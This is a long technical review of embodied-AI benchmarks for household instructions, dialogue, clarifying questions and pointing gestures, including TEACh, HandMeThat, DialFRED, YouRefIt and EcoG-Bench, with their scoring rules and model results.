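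An existing BEHAVIOR task about cooking bacon counts as a success as soon as its goal conditions hold, even if the stove is still on, and burnt bacon counts as cooked. The proposed test is meant to change this kind of scoring. In the sketch of that test, toast alone earns 0.5, egg and toast 0.8, and egg, toast and coffee 1.0. Breakfast keeps its full value for 15 minutes, then loses value steadily, reaching zero at 30 minutes. If the food score is multiplied by the fraction of value remaining, egg and toast after 10 minutes score 0.8, while the full breakfast after 25 minutes scores 1.0 × 5/15 = 0.33. The agent also has unstated duties, such as closing the fridge within a minute.

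The researchers ran GPT-6 Astra in a simulated flat they had built, where it left the fridge open for almost eight minutes while carrying fruit to the table. In another run, it correctly decided to turn off the burner once an egg had set, but a single decision took 8 seconds, and the burner stayed on for about 90 seconds after the egg was ready, charring it. A simulator that paused while the model decided would have hidden this problem. These failures were selected and come without a success rate, so they show what the test can detect but not how often GPT-6 Astra would fail it.

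The proposal would make scores much more relevant to household robots and prevent an agent from relying on recorded movements. An instruction like "make breakfast" also requires far more interpretation than "put the egg in the pan". Scoring would be harder because people disagree about what makes an acceptable breakfast. Cai and colleagues want researchers to check the automatic judge against people's rankings. They also cite a study in which vision-language models judging delicate assembly tasks reached at most 60% balanced accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

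A running clock makes grounding harder to measure, because an agent that understands the request but thinks slowly could score as low as one that misunderstands it. The score could also change with the speed of the internet connection or the load on the company's servers. Researchers could separate these causes by running each request twice, once with the clock running and once with the world paused while the agent thinks. An agent that fails only when the clock is running probably understood the request but was too slow.

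## TEACh and HandMeThat: instructions that depend on dialogue and earlier actions

ALFRED's instructions are fairly complete because workers wrote them after watching the whole task. People who work together usually say much less at the start. One person might ask for coffee, the other asks how many cups, and the first corrects the second for taking out the wrong mug. They can also see what the other has just done, so they don't need to spell out what the situation makes clear. TEACh tests whether agents can act on such conversations, and HandMeThat tests whether they can use a person's earlier actions to interpret a vague request.

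### A commander, a follower and a chat window

To build the TEACh dataset, Padmakumar, Thomason and colleagues (2021) paired online workers in the simulator that ALFRED uses. One worker, the commander, saw the task, a map and both players' views, and could search for any object, but could not touch anything. The other, the follower, could move and handle objects but did not know the task. They communicated only by typed chat, and either could write at any time. In one conversation, the commander asks for coffee in a clean mug and says the mugs are in the microwave. The follower asks how many to make, and the commander answers "One".

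TEACh has twelve types of task. On average, making coffee took 8 messages and 55 follower actions, while preparing breakfast took 28 messages and 295 actions. The pairs completed 3,320 of 4,365 sessions, or 76%, and the dataset contains 3,047 of these. Some pairs failed because they lost their connection or had trouble placing objects in the simulator, so 76% probably understates how well they understood each other.

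Padmakumar and colleagues made three benchmarks from the sessions:

| Benchmark | What the agent receives | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Execution from Dialogue History (EDH) | The messages and the follower's actions up to some point | Make the same changes to the room as the follower made before the next message |
| Trajectory from Dialogue (TfD) | All the messages, with the room in its starting state | Complete the whole task |
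| Two-Agent Task Completion (TATC) | No messages, only what each player can observe | Play both roles, including the conversation |

EDH and TfD use recorded conversations, so the agent can't ask its own questions, and the questions in them reflect what confused someone else. TfD also omits when each message was sent relative to the actions, so a remark like "not that one" may have nothing to refer to.

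The first agent, adapted from the E.T. system used on ALFRED, completed one of 589 TfD test sessions in unseen rooms (0.17%). On EDH, its versions scored between 3.9% and 5.7% in unseen rooms. A version without language input scored 4.2%, so the messages contributed little.

Sarch, Somani and colleagues (2024), in *HELPER-X*, list later TfD results, here for the unseen validation rooms:

| System | Success |
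|---|---|
| E.T. (2021) | 0.5% |
| JARVIS (2022) | 1.8% |
| FILM (2022) | 2.9% |
| DANLI (2022) | 8.0% |
| ECLAIR (2023) | 13.2% |
| HELPER (2023) | 13.7% |
| HELPER-X (2024) | 14.5% |

HELPER-X shows GPT-4 the stored examples that most resemble the conversation, then has it write a plan as a short Python program. The same version completed 34.0% of ALFRED's unseen validation tasks, more than twice its TEACh score. TEACh tasks are also longer, so the conversations may not explain the whole difference. All these systems use models from 2024 or earlier, and current models would probably score higher.

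For TATC, Padmakumar and colleagues spent about 150 hours writing rules for a pair of agents, which completed 24.4% of sessions. The agents completed 55% of the coffee tasks but none of the breakfast tasks. The commander agent sent the follower lists of action names and screen coordinates, so the follower had almost no language to interpret.

### The case against copying the follower

E.T. learned by imitating each action of the recorded follower. Min, Zhu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Don't Copy the Teacher* that matching these actions is the wrong goal for both training and scoring agents, because followers explore, make mistakes and play around.

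Suppose a follower fills a mug with coffee and leaves the machine running. If EDH counts the running machine as a required change, an agent that makes the coffee and then switches the machine off will fail, though it has arguably done a better job. The same agent would pass under TfD, which checks only whether the task was completed. Min and colleagues found unnecessary changes to the coffee machine in 48% of coffee examples from unseen validation rooms. Across all tasks, 36% of examples required at least one unnecessary change of the kinds they checked, such as leaving a tap running or picking up an object without putting it down.

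They also looked for pointless behaviour in the recordings and in three systems. Symbiote and FILM plan in larger steps, whereas E.T. imitates individual actions. The table gives the share of EDH examples in unseen rooms that contain each behaviour:

| Behaviour | Human followers | E.T. | Symbiote | FILM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts an object down and immediately picks it up again | 28.3% | 47.1% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
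| Handles an object unrelated to the task | 13.6% | 20.3% | 30.6% | 12.1% |

E.T. copied and exaggerated the habit of putting things down and picking them up again, sometimes repeating the same useless actions ten or more times. A person might do this once while deciding what to do next, but the recording contains only the movements.

Symbiote learned from the same recordings but rarely repeated the pointless movements. Its training used sub-goals, such as picking up a particular kind of object, so the problem seems to come from copying individual actions rather than from learning from people. Planning in sub-goals did not prevent every kind of mistake, since Symbiote handled unrelated objects more often than E.T. did.

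Padmakumar and colleagues partly addressed the scoring problem by filtering EDH so that only changes that advance the task should count. Min and colleagues analysed the filtered data and report that they still found these problems. They accept that the detours make the data realistic and might help teach an agent to search. That is a good reason to keep the recordings, but not to fail an agent that takes a better route.

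Min and colleagues also tested whether agents used the answers to the follower's questions. They selected examples in which the follower took an object out of a closed container, since the follower would often have had to ask where it was. In unseen rooms, E.T. succeeded in 2.4% of these examples and FILM in 1.3%, but neither ever succeeded by using the answer. These are only about 13 and 7 successes, so the evidence is limited. An agent also gets no credit if it takes a fork from the table when the answer mentioned one in a cabinet. This is reasonable for checking whether the agent used the answer, but as a general score it would penalise a valid alternative, which is Min and colleagues' objection to EDH.

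### HandMeThat: earlier actions as a clue

*HandMeThat* (Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum, 2022) gives an example in which a woman takes fruit out of the refrigerator, puts it on the countertop, and then asks a robot, "can you hand me that one on the table please?" The table holds a dry rag, a knife and a cooked burger, and all three fit her words. Her actions suggest that she is about to slice the fruit, so the robot should bring the knife, the only one of the three that would help.

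HandMeThat has 10,000 such episodes, all generated by a program and presented as text. Each has 14 locations and usually more than 200 movable objects. The program picks a hidden goal, such as slicing all the apples and putting them in a jar, and computes an efficient plan for the simulated person. It stops the plan at a random point and chooses a request that would help, using the score

score = 3U − 1.5c

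A request's score is 3U − 1.5c, where U is the number of steps the request would save, averaged over all the objects that fit it, and c is the number of details it specifies. The probability of a request is proportional to e^score. In a variant of the fruit example, a knife and a bowl are in the sink. Getting the knife saves three steps, while getting the bowl adds one. "The knife in the sink" has two details and scores 3 × 3 − 1.5 × 2 = 6. "Something in the sink" has one detail, saves one step on average and scores 3 × 1 − 1.5 × 1 = 1.5. The program is about 90 times as likely to choose the first request as the second.

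Next, the program decides how much of the request to put into words. It weighs the length of each phrase against the chance that a sensible listener would understand it, so "the knife in the sink" may come out as "Bring me that". The episodes fall into four levels:

1. The words alone identify what the person wants.
2. The robot also has to infer the person's goal.
3. The robot also has to consider why the person chose those words. If there are books all over the room and a single coat on the sofa, "pass that from the sofa" probably refers to a book, because "the coat" would have been enough for the coat.
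4. Even all of this leaves more than one possibility, such as which fruit to pack for a picnic.

The robot earns 100 points for fulfilling the request and loses one point for each action, up to a limit of 40 actions. It scores 96 if it brings the knife in four actions and −40 if it never finds the knife.

When the robot could see only the objects at its current location, people playing the robot succeeded in 76%, 52%, 20% and 8% of episodes on the four levels. They could choose only one object per episode, and they played 25 episodes per level, so one episode changes the success rate by four percentage points. A trained network succeeded in 25.5%, 10.4%, 3.9% and 5.3% of episodes.

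Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions*, used a later version of the dataset in which all objects are visible from the start. They tested whether it helps to work out what the person wants before planning any actions:

| Who or what plays the robot | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 80% | 40% | 30% |
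| Rule: choose the kind of object the person has been handling | 100% | 64% | 39% | 29% |
| GPT-4 Turbo with advice and examples | 82% | 25% | 13% | 9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, working out the request first | 80% | 36% | 18% | 17% |
| Small trained model | 78% | 55% | 36% | 38% |
| Small trained model, working out the request first | 89% | 74% | 52% | 43% |

The extra step helped both models at every level where the words were ambiguous. This is good evidence that it helps to infer the person's intention separately, although GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model.

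The small model's lead over people on the two hardest levels is less impressive because it had trained on episodes from the same generator. It could learn which objects tend to be requested, while the people had only an introduction to the task. On level 4, which deliberately gives too little information, learning these tendencies is probably the main way to beat a person. In one case, GPT-4 Turbo brought a radish to someone making soup, a sensible guess that counted as a mistake because the program's goals don't connect radishes with soup.

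The simulated speaker also shortens requests as if the robot already knew the hidden goal, which is unrealistic. Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum acknowledge that this makes some level 3 requests impossible to resolve. A real person would probably notice the robot's confusion, or point at the knife to begin with.

### DialFRED: how much a question is worth

When earlier actions do not make an instruction clear, the agent can ask questions. *DialFRED* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2022) adapted ALFRED for this purpose. Its tasks are short, such as opening the microwave, but the instruction often leaves out where the object is or what it looks like. The agent can ask about an object's location or appearance, or which way to turn. A program answers by filling in a template with the simulator's data, producing sentences such as "The fork is behind you on the countertop."

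The dataset also has 53,000 questions and answers from people, who chose a useful question for each task, then watched a demonstration and answered it. Two workers saw each task, and their choices of question agreed only slightly more often than chance (a kappa of 0.13, where 1 is perfect agreement), so there is evidently no single correct question for an agent to learn.

Gao and colleagues trained one model to carry out tasks and another to ask questions. The questioning model earned 1 point if the task succeeded and lost 0.05 for each question and 0.01 for each step. A question that saves no steps is therefore worth asking only if it raises the chance of success by more than five percentage points.

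| Questions | Success in unseen rooms | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 0 |
| Random | 27.9% | 0.81 |
| Random, but only when the agent is unsure | 29.5% | 0.52 |
| Every valid question, at the start | 32.0% | 3.24 |
| Learned, at the start | 32.7% | 0.37 |
| Learned, every five actions | 33.6% | 0.71 |
| Learned, after every action | 34.7% | 21.39 |

Asking random questions gives almost two-thirds of the improvement between asking no questions and using the learned version that can ask every five actions. Much of the benefit therefore came from having more information, and less came from choosing the right question. In the last row, where the researchers reduced the penalty for asking, the agent asked about 21 more questions per task and gained one percentage point.

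Some answers also give away part of the solution. The program works out which way to tell the agent to turn by looking up where the expert demonstration ended, and an agent that follows this direction has resolved very little ambiguity. HELPER-X, which asked only about locations and which of several similar objects to use, gained much less from its questions, rising from 16.5% to 19.0%.

### Tests of when to ask, 2025–2026

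An agent that always asks for clarification will eventually get the right mug, but it will annoy people with unnecessary questions. *AmbiK* (2025) therefore pairs ambiguous kitchen instructions with unambiguous versions, 2,000 instructions in all, so researchers can check whether a language model asks only when it needs to. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) treats recognising that information is missing as a separate ability that must come before asking.

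Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, combined asking with a search through simulated homes. The user says "Bring the cup" but wants a particular green one, and there may be several cups in different rooms. Besides the success rate, they use a score that penalises asking too little or too much:

score = S / (1 + |r − K| + i)

S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, K is the smallest number of questions needed to identify the object, r is the number of relevant questions asked, and i is the number of irrelevant ones. When K is 2, an agent that asks only the two necessary questions and succeeds scores 1. If it also asks one irrelevant question, it scores 1/2. If it guesses correctly without asking any questions, it scores 1/3.

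| Agent, in unseen homes | Success | Question score | Questions asked ÷ minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a full text description of the home | 96.2% | 49.7% | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o with text about what it has found so far | 61.8% | 46.9% | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o with camera images | 25.2% | 20.1% | 1.9 |
| Small model trained on examples | 48.2% | 46.9% | 1.5 |
| Small model trained with rewards | 89.8% | 63.2% | 2.6 |

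Both GPT-4o versions that used text had worked examples, so the fall from 96% to 62% shows how much harder the task is when the agent must first find the cups. The reward-trained model did best among agents without a full description, but it asked 2.6 times as many questions as necessary. Its success rate fell to 65.2% when the new tasks required more questions than the training tasks.

*Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (Mi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents REAL-Bench, a set of 241 tasks and the most recent of these tests to include physical handling of objects. In one example, a user asks for snacks from the dining table, and the agent finds bread and two different doughnuts. The agent asks which the user would prefer, and the user chooses the white doughnut. An 8-billion-parameter model trained for this environment succeeded in 56.9% of the interactive tasks, more than the leading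 commercial models that Mi and colleagues tested.

General models differ in how readily they ask users questions. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each worked through 100 sessions of office tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked the user a question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. These were software tasks, so the rates could differ for a robot, which may break something if it guesses wrong.

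### Simulated partners and real ones

In nearly all of these tests, a program answers the questions. DialFRED's program gives correct answers from the simulator's records, whereas one of ALFRED's human workers called an egg a potato. In REAL-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash plays the user, following a written profile that can limit its requests to objects in the scene. With that limit, it won't ask for milk when there is none left, though a real person might.

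The restrictions on questions are a more serious problem. Ramrakhya and colleagues allow only yes-or-no questions about an object's attributes, location or size, because they could not reliably score open-ended ones. The navigation agent in *Ask When It Pays* (2026) can phrase its questions freely, but each must belong to one of four types with a fixed penalty. The most useful question to ask the woman with the fruit might be "What are you making?", which is neither a yes-or-no question nor one of DialFRED's three types. An agent trained under such restrictions learns to choose among the permitted types of question, and may not learn to ask about the person's plans.

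The best evidence for simulated partners comes from *Benchmarking Interaction, Beyond Policy* (2026), in which an agent searches for a particular object and can ask questions about it. Its success rate was similar whether a model or a person answered. People took between 4 and 15 seconds per answer, while the model could reply in about two. This supports using a model to answer questions about a known target, at least for Gemini 3 Flash, the only questioner tested. But the people only answered questions, whereas the speaker in HandMeThat is also cooking or tidying up, so the comparison can't show whether a simulated partner would interrupt, change a request or correct a mistake as a person would. Padmakumar and colleagues planned to put people into TEACh's live two-player benchmark, which would test this more directly.

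## YouRefIt: identifying an object from words and pointing

YouRefIt tests whether a model can find an object in a picture when a person in the scene points at it and describes it in a few words. The woman in HandMeThat could have avoided the confusion over "that one on the table" by pointing at the knife, because "that" is a deictic expression, a word whose referent depends on the situation and often on a gesture. Other researchers have tested agents that must walk to the object, and have recorded people pointing things out to a moving robot.

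### Speech and pointing in 1980

*Put-That-There* (Bolt, 1980) described a system at MIT that combined speech with pointing. The user wore a position sensor on one wrist, sat facing a wall-sized screen, and could create, move, change and delete coloured shapes. The speech recogniser accepted up to five words per sentence from a vocabulary of at most 120.

In "put that there", the user spoke the action and pointed to the object and the place. The computer read the pointing position when the user said "that" and again at "there", so the user could pause before "there" while choosing a spot. Pointing also let the user move a shape without knowing its name, or put it in an empty area with no landmark to mention.

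The system avoided most of the difficulty of reading a gesture. A small cross on the screen marked the computer's estimate of where the user was pointing, so the user could correct the aim before speaking. The computer also stored the position of every shape. When the user referred to a shape, it briefly faded, which is evidence of understanding in Clark and Brennan's sense. Another description of the project, by Bolt, Schmandt and Hulteen, adds that the system could ask aloud about ambiguous input. Someone pointing in a kitchen has no such cross to aim with, and a robot there must work out from camera images both where the arm points and what is there.

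### Filming people at home

For *YouRefIt*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) asked paid online workers to film themselves pointing at objects and naming them to the camera as if it were another person. Each video had to include more than ten objects, in their usual places. After each reference, the worker tapped the object to confirm which one they meant, and the researchers later cut out the tap. The 432 videos of indoor scenes gave 4,195 clips, each with one reference to one object.

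YouRefIt's sentences average 3.7 words, compared with 8.4 and 14.4 in two datasets of descriptions without gestures. Chen, Li and colleagues think people use fewer words when they can also point. This is plausible, but the short sentences alone are weak evidence for it, because three other datasets without gestures in their comparison average 3.5 to 3.6 words per sentence.

In the image task, a model receives the sentence and one frame in which the person holds the pointing pose. It has to draw a box around the object. The score depends on how well this box overlaps the correct one, a measure called intersection over union:

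IoU = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one box

Suppose the model's box is the right size but too far left by a quarter of its width. It shares 75% of its area with the correct box, and together the two cover 1.25 times the area of one box, so the IoU is 0.75/1.25 = 0.6. This counts as correct at thresholds of 0.25 and 0.5, but not at 0.75. At 0.75, a box of the right size can be off sideways by at most one-seventh of its width, or 4 pixels for a cup 28 pixels wide.

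For each kind of information, the table gives the scores of the model that did best at the 0.25 threshold, with people's scores in the last row:

| Information used | IoU above 0.25 | IoU above 0.5 | IoU above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 34.3% | 25.7% | 9.1% |
| Gesture only | 41.4% | 30.6% | 10.8% |
| Both | 54.7% | 40.5% | 14.0% |
| People, using both | 94.2% | 85.8% | 53.3% |

People's score falls by 41 percentage points between the loosest and strictest thresholds, although they presumably chose the same objects at both. The 0.25 column therefore best shows whether a model found the right object, and the 0.75 column largely measures how precisely it drew the box.

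For the words-only test, the researchers erased the person from each image and filled in the background with software. The models in the table differ in design as well as input, but two closer comparisons show the effect of removing one input. One model fell from 49.2% to 34.3% at the 0.25 threshold when trained without the person. The best model fell from 54.7% to 41.4% without the sentence. Words and gestures were thus about equally useful to the 2021 models.

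Chen, Li and colleagues randomly divided the clips between training and testing. Each video supplied about ten clips, so many test images probably show a room and a person that also appear in the training set. The scores may therefore be a poor measure of how well a model would do in a new home.

In the video task, the model also has to find the frames in which the person holds the pose. A network that processed each frame separately scored 34.5 on F1, which combines the share of its chosen frames that were correct with the share of correct frames it found. A network with a memory of earlier frames scored 45.4. But when the researchers supplied the correct frames, memory did not help to locate the object, so the movement was mainly useful for finding the right frames.

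A robot with a running camera needs to know when the person is pointing, and the image task supplies that moment. Later work has concentrated on the image task, partly because, as Eyiokur, Yaman and colleagues (2025) note in *CAPE*, the videos are not publicly available. Each clip in the video task refers to only one object, so the task does not test matching several gestures to several words, as EcoG-Bench does.

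### Where a pointing arm points

People who point tend to place their fingertip between their eye and the object, as if reaching to touch it. *Understanding Embodied Reference with Touch-Line Transformer* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls the line from eye to fingertip the virtual touch line. The paper cites experiments suggesting that onlookers extend the line of the arm instead and misjudge the target as a result.

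The two lines can lead to different places. Suppose a person's eye is 1.6 m above the floor and their shoulder is 1.4 m above it. They point with a straight arm, so that their fingertip is 0.7 m in front of them and 1.2 m above the floor. The line from the eye to the fingertip drops 0.4 m over that distance and meets the floor 2.8 m away. The line of the arm drops 0.2 m and meets the floor 4.9 m away. A robot that followed the arm would look for a dropped toy about two metres too far away.

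Li, Chen and colleagues marked both lines in the YouRefIt images and measured how well each one lined up with the target. For an eye at e, a fingertip at f and the centre of the object at o, the measure is

cos θ = (f − e) · (o − e) / (|f − e| × |o − e|)

Pointing accuracy was measured by the cosine of the angle between a line along the person's gesture and the direction to the object, which equals 1 when the line points exactly at the object. The average was 0.990 for the touch line, which runs from the eye to the fingertip, and 0.958 for the line from elbow to wrist. These correspond to angles of about 8° and 17°.

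They then trained a model to predict one of these lines along with the box. If the predicted box was less well aligned with the line than the true box was, they penalized the model by the difference between the two boxes' cosines.

| Model | IoU above 0.25 | IoU above 0.5 | IoU above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model from 2021 | 54.7% | 40.5% | 14.0% |
| New model, person erased | 59.1% | 51.3% | 32.4% |
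| New model, no line | 64.9% | 57.4% | 37.2% |
| New model, elbow to wrist | 69.5% | 60.7% | 35.5% |
| New model, eye to fingertip | 71.1% | 63.5% | 39.0% |

The touch line did better than the forearm at every threshold, by 1.6 to 3.5 points. At the strictest threshold, the new model beat the 2021 model by 25 points, a gain Li, Chen and colleagues emphasise, but it was already 23 points ahead without using any line. The new model scored higher with the person erased from the images than the 2021 model did with the gesture visible.

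The researchers replaced every sentence with "object" to make the words less informative, then retrained the model. At the 0.25 threshold, it scored 49.4% with the touch line and 49.2% without a line. The small difference is surprising, because the line should matter most when the words don't identify anything. The model may have learned to follow the gesture without being taught the line, or it may often have chosen whichever object was most prominent. A version with neither the sentence nor the person would help distinguish between these explanations.

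The touch line also has exceptions. Eyiokur and colleagues point out that people sometimes look at the robot or camera while pointing, and then the line from wrist to fingertip can fit better. They trained a separate model for each line and chose between the two answers partly by using CLIP to check which box matched the words. This beat earlier results by about four points at the 0.25 threshold. A single model given both lines did worse than one given only the head-to-fingertip line. *AD-DINO* (2024) argues that both the touch line and the arm line can fail at close range, where people bend their arms to fit the space. This could matter for a robot working beside someone at a kitchen counter.

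Even a perfect line would not always single out one object. In one failure that Li, Chen and colleagues describe, the line passes through two bottles, and the model has to use the words to tell which is the body lotion.

The reverse problem, where the words fit several objects and only the gesture shows which one is meant, remains difficult in 2026. In *Spatial Latent Reasoning for Embodied Reference Understanding*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained models to represent the fingertip's position and the finger's direction internally before predicting the box. Their method reached 77.6% on YouRefIt at the 0.5 threshold, 5.2 points above the previous best result, although the evaluations differed. People scored 85.8% in the original study.

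They also used EgoPoint-Ground, a set of images taken from the pointing person's viewpoint. Their best model found the object in 87.8% of examples at the 0.5 threshold, close to the human score of 90.9%. On a subset with visually similar objects, the same model scored only 45.8%. The human figure is for the full test, and people may also find the subset harder. Still, the drop suggests that a model can come close to people overall while often failing when the gesture matters most. A more direct test would use pairs of photographs that differ only in the direction of pointing, with the same sentence for both.

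### Walking to the object

A model that draws a box is given a picture that contains the object, but an agent that has to walk to the object may start with it out of view. The agent must turn the gesture into a direction in the room, keep track of that direction as its position changes, avoid the furniture and recognise when to stop.

*Communicative Learning with Natural Gestures for Embodied Navigation Agents with Human-in-the-Scene* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) studied this in the simulated rooms of AI2-THOR, which ALFRED also uses. Volunteers wore a virtual-reality headset that showed them the room and the target. They guided the agent with whatever gestures they liked, while sensors recorded their bodies and hands. The agents trained on these recordings because training took too many episodes for a person to watch.

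The agent received a label for the kind of object, such as "chair", along with colour and depth images. If there were several chairs, the label did not say which one the person meant. An episode succeeded if the agent stopped within 1.5 m of the target with the target in view. The researchers compared three conditions:

- **No gesture:** the agent had only the label and the images.
- **Referencing gesture:** it also received a recording of someone indicating the target.
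- **Intervention gesture:** it received a warning gesture whenever it faced more than 90° away from the target.

These are the success rates in new rooms, counting only the agent's first stop except in the last row:

| Room | No gesture | Referencing gesture | Intervention gesture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 11.5% | 19.2% | 40.3% |
| Living room | 3.5% | 2.7% | 9.5% |
| Bedroom | 8.7% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
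| Bathroom | 11.9% | 19.9% | 35.0% |
| Average | 8.9% | 14.3% | 26.3% |
| Average, unlimited stops | 40.4% | 38.0% | 68.7% |

Referencing gestures raised the average by about five points, but did not help in living rooms. They also did not help on average when the agent could stop as often as it liked, since it could try one place after another.

Intervention gestures were much more useful, and the agent learned their meaning without being told. In one example, it turned on the spot until the warnings ended, then moved forward. But the software used the target's true location to decide when to show a warning, so the warnings always indicated whether the target was in front of the agent or behind it. A real person would probably react more slowly and less consistently. The agent also received the gestures as joint measurements, so it didn't have to recognise an arm in a camera image.

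The navigation task's test of success is looser than YouRefIt's in one respect. If two cups stand side by side on a table, an agent that stops within 1.5 m of both, with both in view, succeeds whichever one the person meant. In YouRefIt, a box around the wrong cup would fail. A robot that has to fetch the cup needs to both reach it and identify it.

### Pointing things out to a robot

YouRefIt's speakers addressed a stationary camera. For *Embodied Referring Expression Comprehension in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), Islam, Gladstone and colleagues placed a camera on a mobile robot, which a researcher steered by remote control. The speakers wore glasses that recorded their own view and where they were looking. The resulting dataset, Refer360, shows each reference from both the speaker's and the robot's point of view.

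Refer360 contains 13,990 interactions with 66 participants. About 77% of the interactions took place in a laboratory, and the rest took place in homes and outdoors. The researchers suggested using both speech and gestures in some sessions and left the choice to the speaker in others. Speakers could also choose whose perspective to take. "The couch to my right" and "the lamp to your left" both require the robot to work out whose left or right the speaker means, and the answer can change when the robot moves.

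Afterwards, 63 participants said they preferred to combine speech with gestures, two preferred speech alone, and none preferred gestures alone. The suggestion to use both may have influenced some of them, but it probably doesn't fully explain such a lopsided result.

Islam and colleagues tested four existing vision-and-language models, with and without an added module that strengthens the most relevant visual and language features. The table shows the best of the module's versions at the 0.25 threshold:

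| Model | Without the module | Best version with it |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 25.8% | 29.2% |
| ViLT | 36.5% | 37.1% |
| BLIP-2 | 29.4% | 26.8% |
| Dual-Encoder | 31.1% | 31.4% |

The paper describes the improvement as consistent, but the module made BLIP-2 worse and barely changed two of the other models. All the scores are low, though these models are fairly old and newer ones would probably do better. The results combine all the locations, so they don't show whether outdoor scenes are harder. They also don't show how much a robot would gain by moving for a better view, because the models did not control the robot.

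### PointArena: pointing in answer to text

*PointArena* (2025) also tests pointing, but the model points instead of interpreting a human gesture. Given an image and a request to point to, for example, the leftmost tree, it returns the coordinates of one or more points. An answer is correct if it has the right number of points and covers every target. The 982 examples cover positions, useful parts such as handles, counting, positions relative to a marked point, and questions that require reasoning.

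A model could do well on *PointArena* and still be unable to tell where a person's arm is pointing, because the text has to identify the target. The closest exception is the examples with a marked point, where a model might have to find the item nearest a dot. But the dot is already in the right part of the image, so the model doesn't have to follow a gesture there. When someone points and says "this cup" in front of five cups, the model has to estimate the line of the gesture and follow it through the scene to the right cup.

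Training on examples of pointing greatly improved scores. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had such training, scored 52.3%, while its predecessor without it scored 17.4%. Asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to reason in words first lowered its score from 46.8% to 30.9%, although this may not hold for models from 2026.

In another test, ten people typed commands to a robot arm, which picked up or put down objects wherever a model pointed. *PointArena* reports that the robot's success closely followed the benchmark scores (R² = 0.92, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship). The comparison covered only two models and a person, so it is weak evidence that the benchmark predicts how useful a model will be for guiding a robot.

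## EcoG-Bench: matching spoken words to gestures in time

Someone at a workbench says "put this here", pointing first at a screwdriver and then at an empty part of the bench. Because "this" and "here" are deictic, a transcript of the command identifies neither the object nor the place. *From Speech-to-Spatial* (2026) describes how Bolt's "Put-That-There" system treated such words as temporary variables and used pointing to fill them in. When a command has two such words and two gestures, the listener also has to work out which gesture belongs to which word. If the listener swaps the gestures in "put this in front of this", the resulting action makes sense but is wrong.

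Timing helps match words to gestures because people usually point at about the moment they say the corresponding word. Deichler, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Generate Pointing Gestures in Situated Embodied Conversational Agents*, recorded an actor pointing at targets in a motion-capture studio. The hand moved into position, stayed there briefly and then withdrew. The arm was best aligned with the target during that brief hold, called the gesture stroke. A camera image from half a second earlier or later may show the hand passing over something else.

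Unlike YouRefIt, EcoG-Bench tests the matching of spoken words to gestures by their timing. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues introduced it in *Listening with the Eyes* in March 2026. "EcoG" is short for "Egocentric Co-Speech Grounding".

### From silent pointing to four referents

The benchmark has 811 first-person video clips, 367 in English and 444 in Chinese, each lasting 4 to 12 seconds. They come from pairs of people working together in industrial, kitchen and office settings, where one person gave commands and the other followed them. The researchers told the speakers to avoid detailed descriptions and to say words like "this" and "there" while pointing. The commands follow six templates, which form four levels:

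| Level | Command | Referents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pointing without speech | 1 |
| 2 | "Take this." | 1 |
| 3 | "Put this here." | 2 |
| 3 | "Put this in front of this." | 2 |
| 4 | "Put this to the right of this, and take it." | 3 |
| 4 | "Put this to the right of this", followed by "put this to the left of that" | 4 |

For each referent, a model has to pass three tests:

- What: it chooses the right description from a list of six to eight options in the scene. If there are two identical cups, the list distinguishes them by location.
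- Where: it gives a point in the last frame of the clip. For an object, the point has to lie on the object. For an empty place, it has to be within 100 pixels of the spot that an annotator marked.
- When: it gives a time in milliseconds that falls within the gesture stroke.

A referent counts as correct only if the model passes all three. A stricter score for whole clips requires every referent in the clip to be correct.

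Under these rules, a fairly capable model can score very low. If a model passed each test 80% of the time, and the tests were independent, it would get one referent right 0.8³ = 51% of the time, two in a row 26% and four in a row 7%. The tests are not independent, though, because a model that follows the wrong gesture will often get the object, the point and the time wrong together. Zhou and colleagues found that such joint failures made up a large share of the errors.

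### The drop from one referent to two

People passed all three tests for 96.9% of referents. Gemini 3 Pro did best of the eleven models when each received its usual kind of input, and it scored 17.0%:

| Level | People, all three tests | Gemini 3 Pro, all three tests | Gemini 3 Pro, whole clip | Gemini 3 Pro, right object or place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.2% | 30.2% | 30.2% | 79.9% |
| 2 | 97.5% | 29.2% | 29.2% | 71.5% |
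| 3 | 97.2% | 10.6% | 1.8% | 51.9% |
| 4 | 96.4% | 10.2% | 0.4% | 64.5% |
| Overall | 96.9% | 17.0% | 10.9% | 63.9% |

Gemini 3 Pro chose the right description 63.9% of the time, so it usually recognised the target but failed to give a correct point or time for it. The percentages imply that it completed 82 clips with a single referent but only six of the more than 500 clips with two or more.

Compounding explains some of this, but not why the score for individual referents fell from 29.2% on level 2 to 10.6% on level 3. If two referents had each been as easy as one, the model would have completed about 8.5% of level 3 clips instead of 1.8%. Level 3 may be harder because the model has two gestures to tell apart. Level 3 also introduces empty places as targets, which could be harder to choose from a list. On level 4, where the templates mention only objects, the model chose the right description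 more often than on level 3 but was no better at passing all three tests together.

Gemini 3 Pro failed about 70% of the level 1 clips, which have no speech. Its score hardly changes at level 2, which adds a word but still has only one gesture. Only levels 3 and 4 can test matching, so much of the model's difficulty comes from interpreting the gesture or giving exact answers about it.

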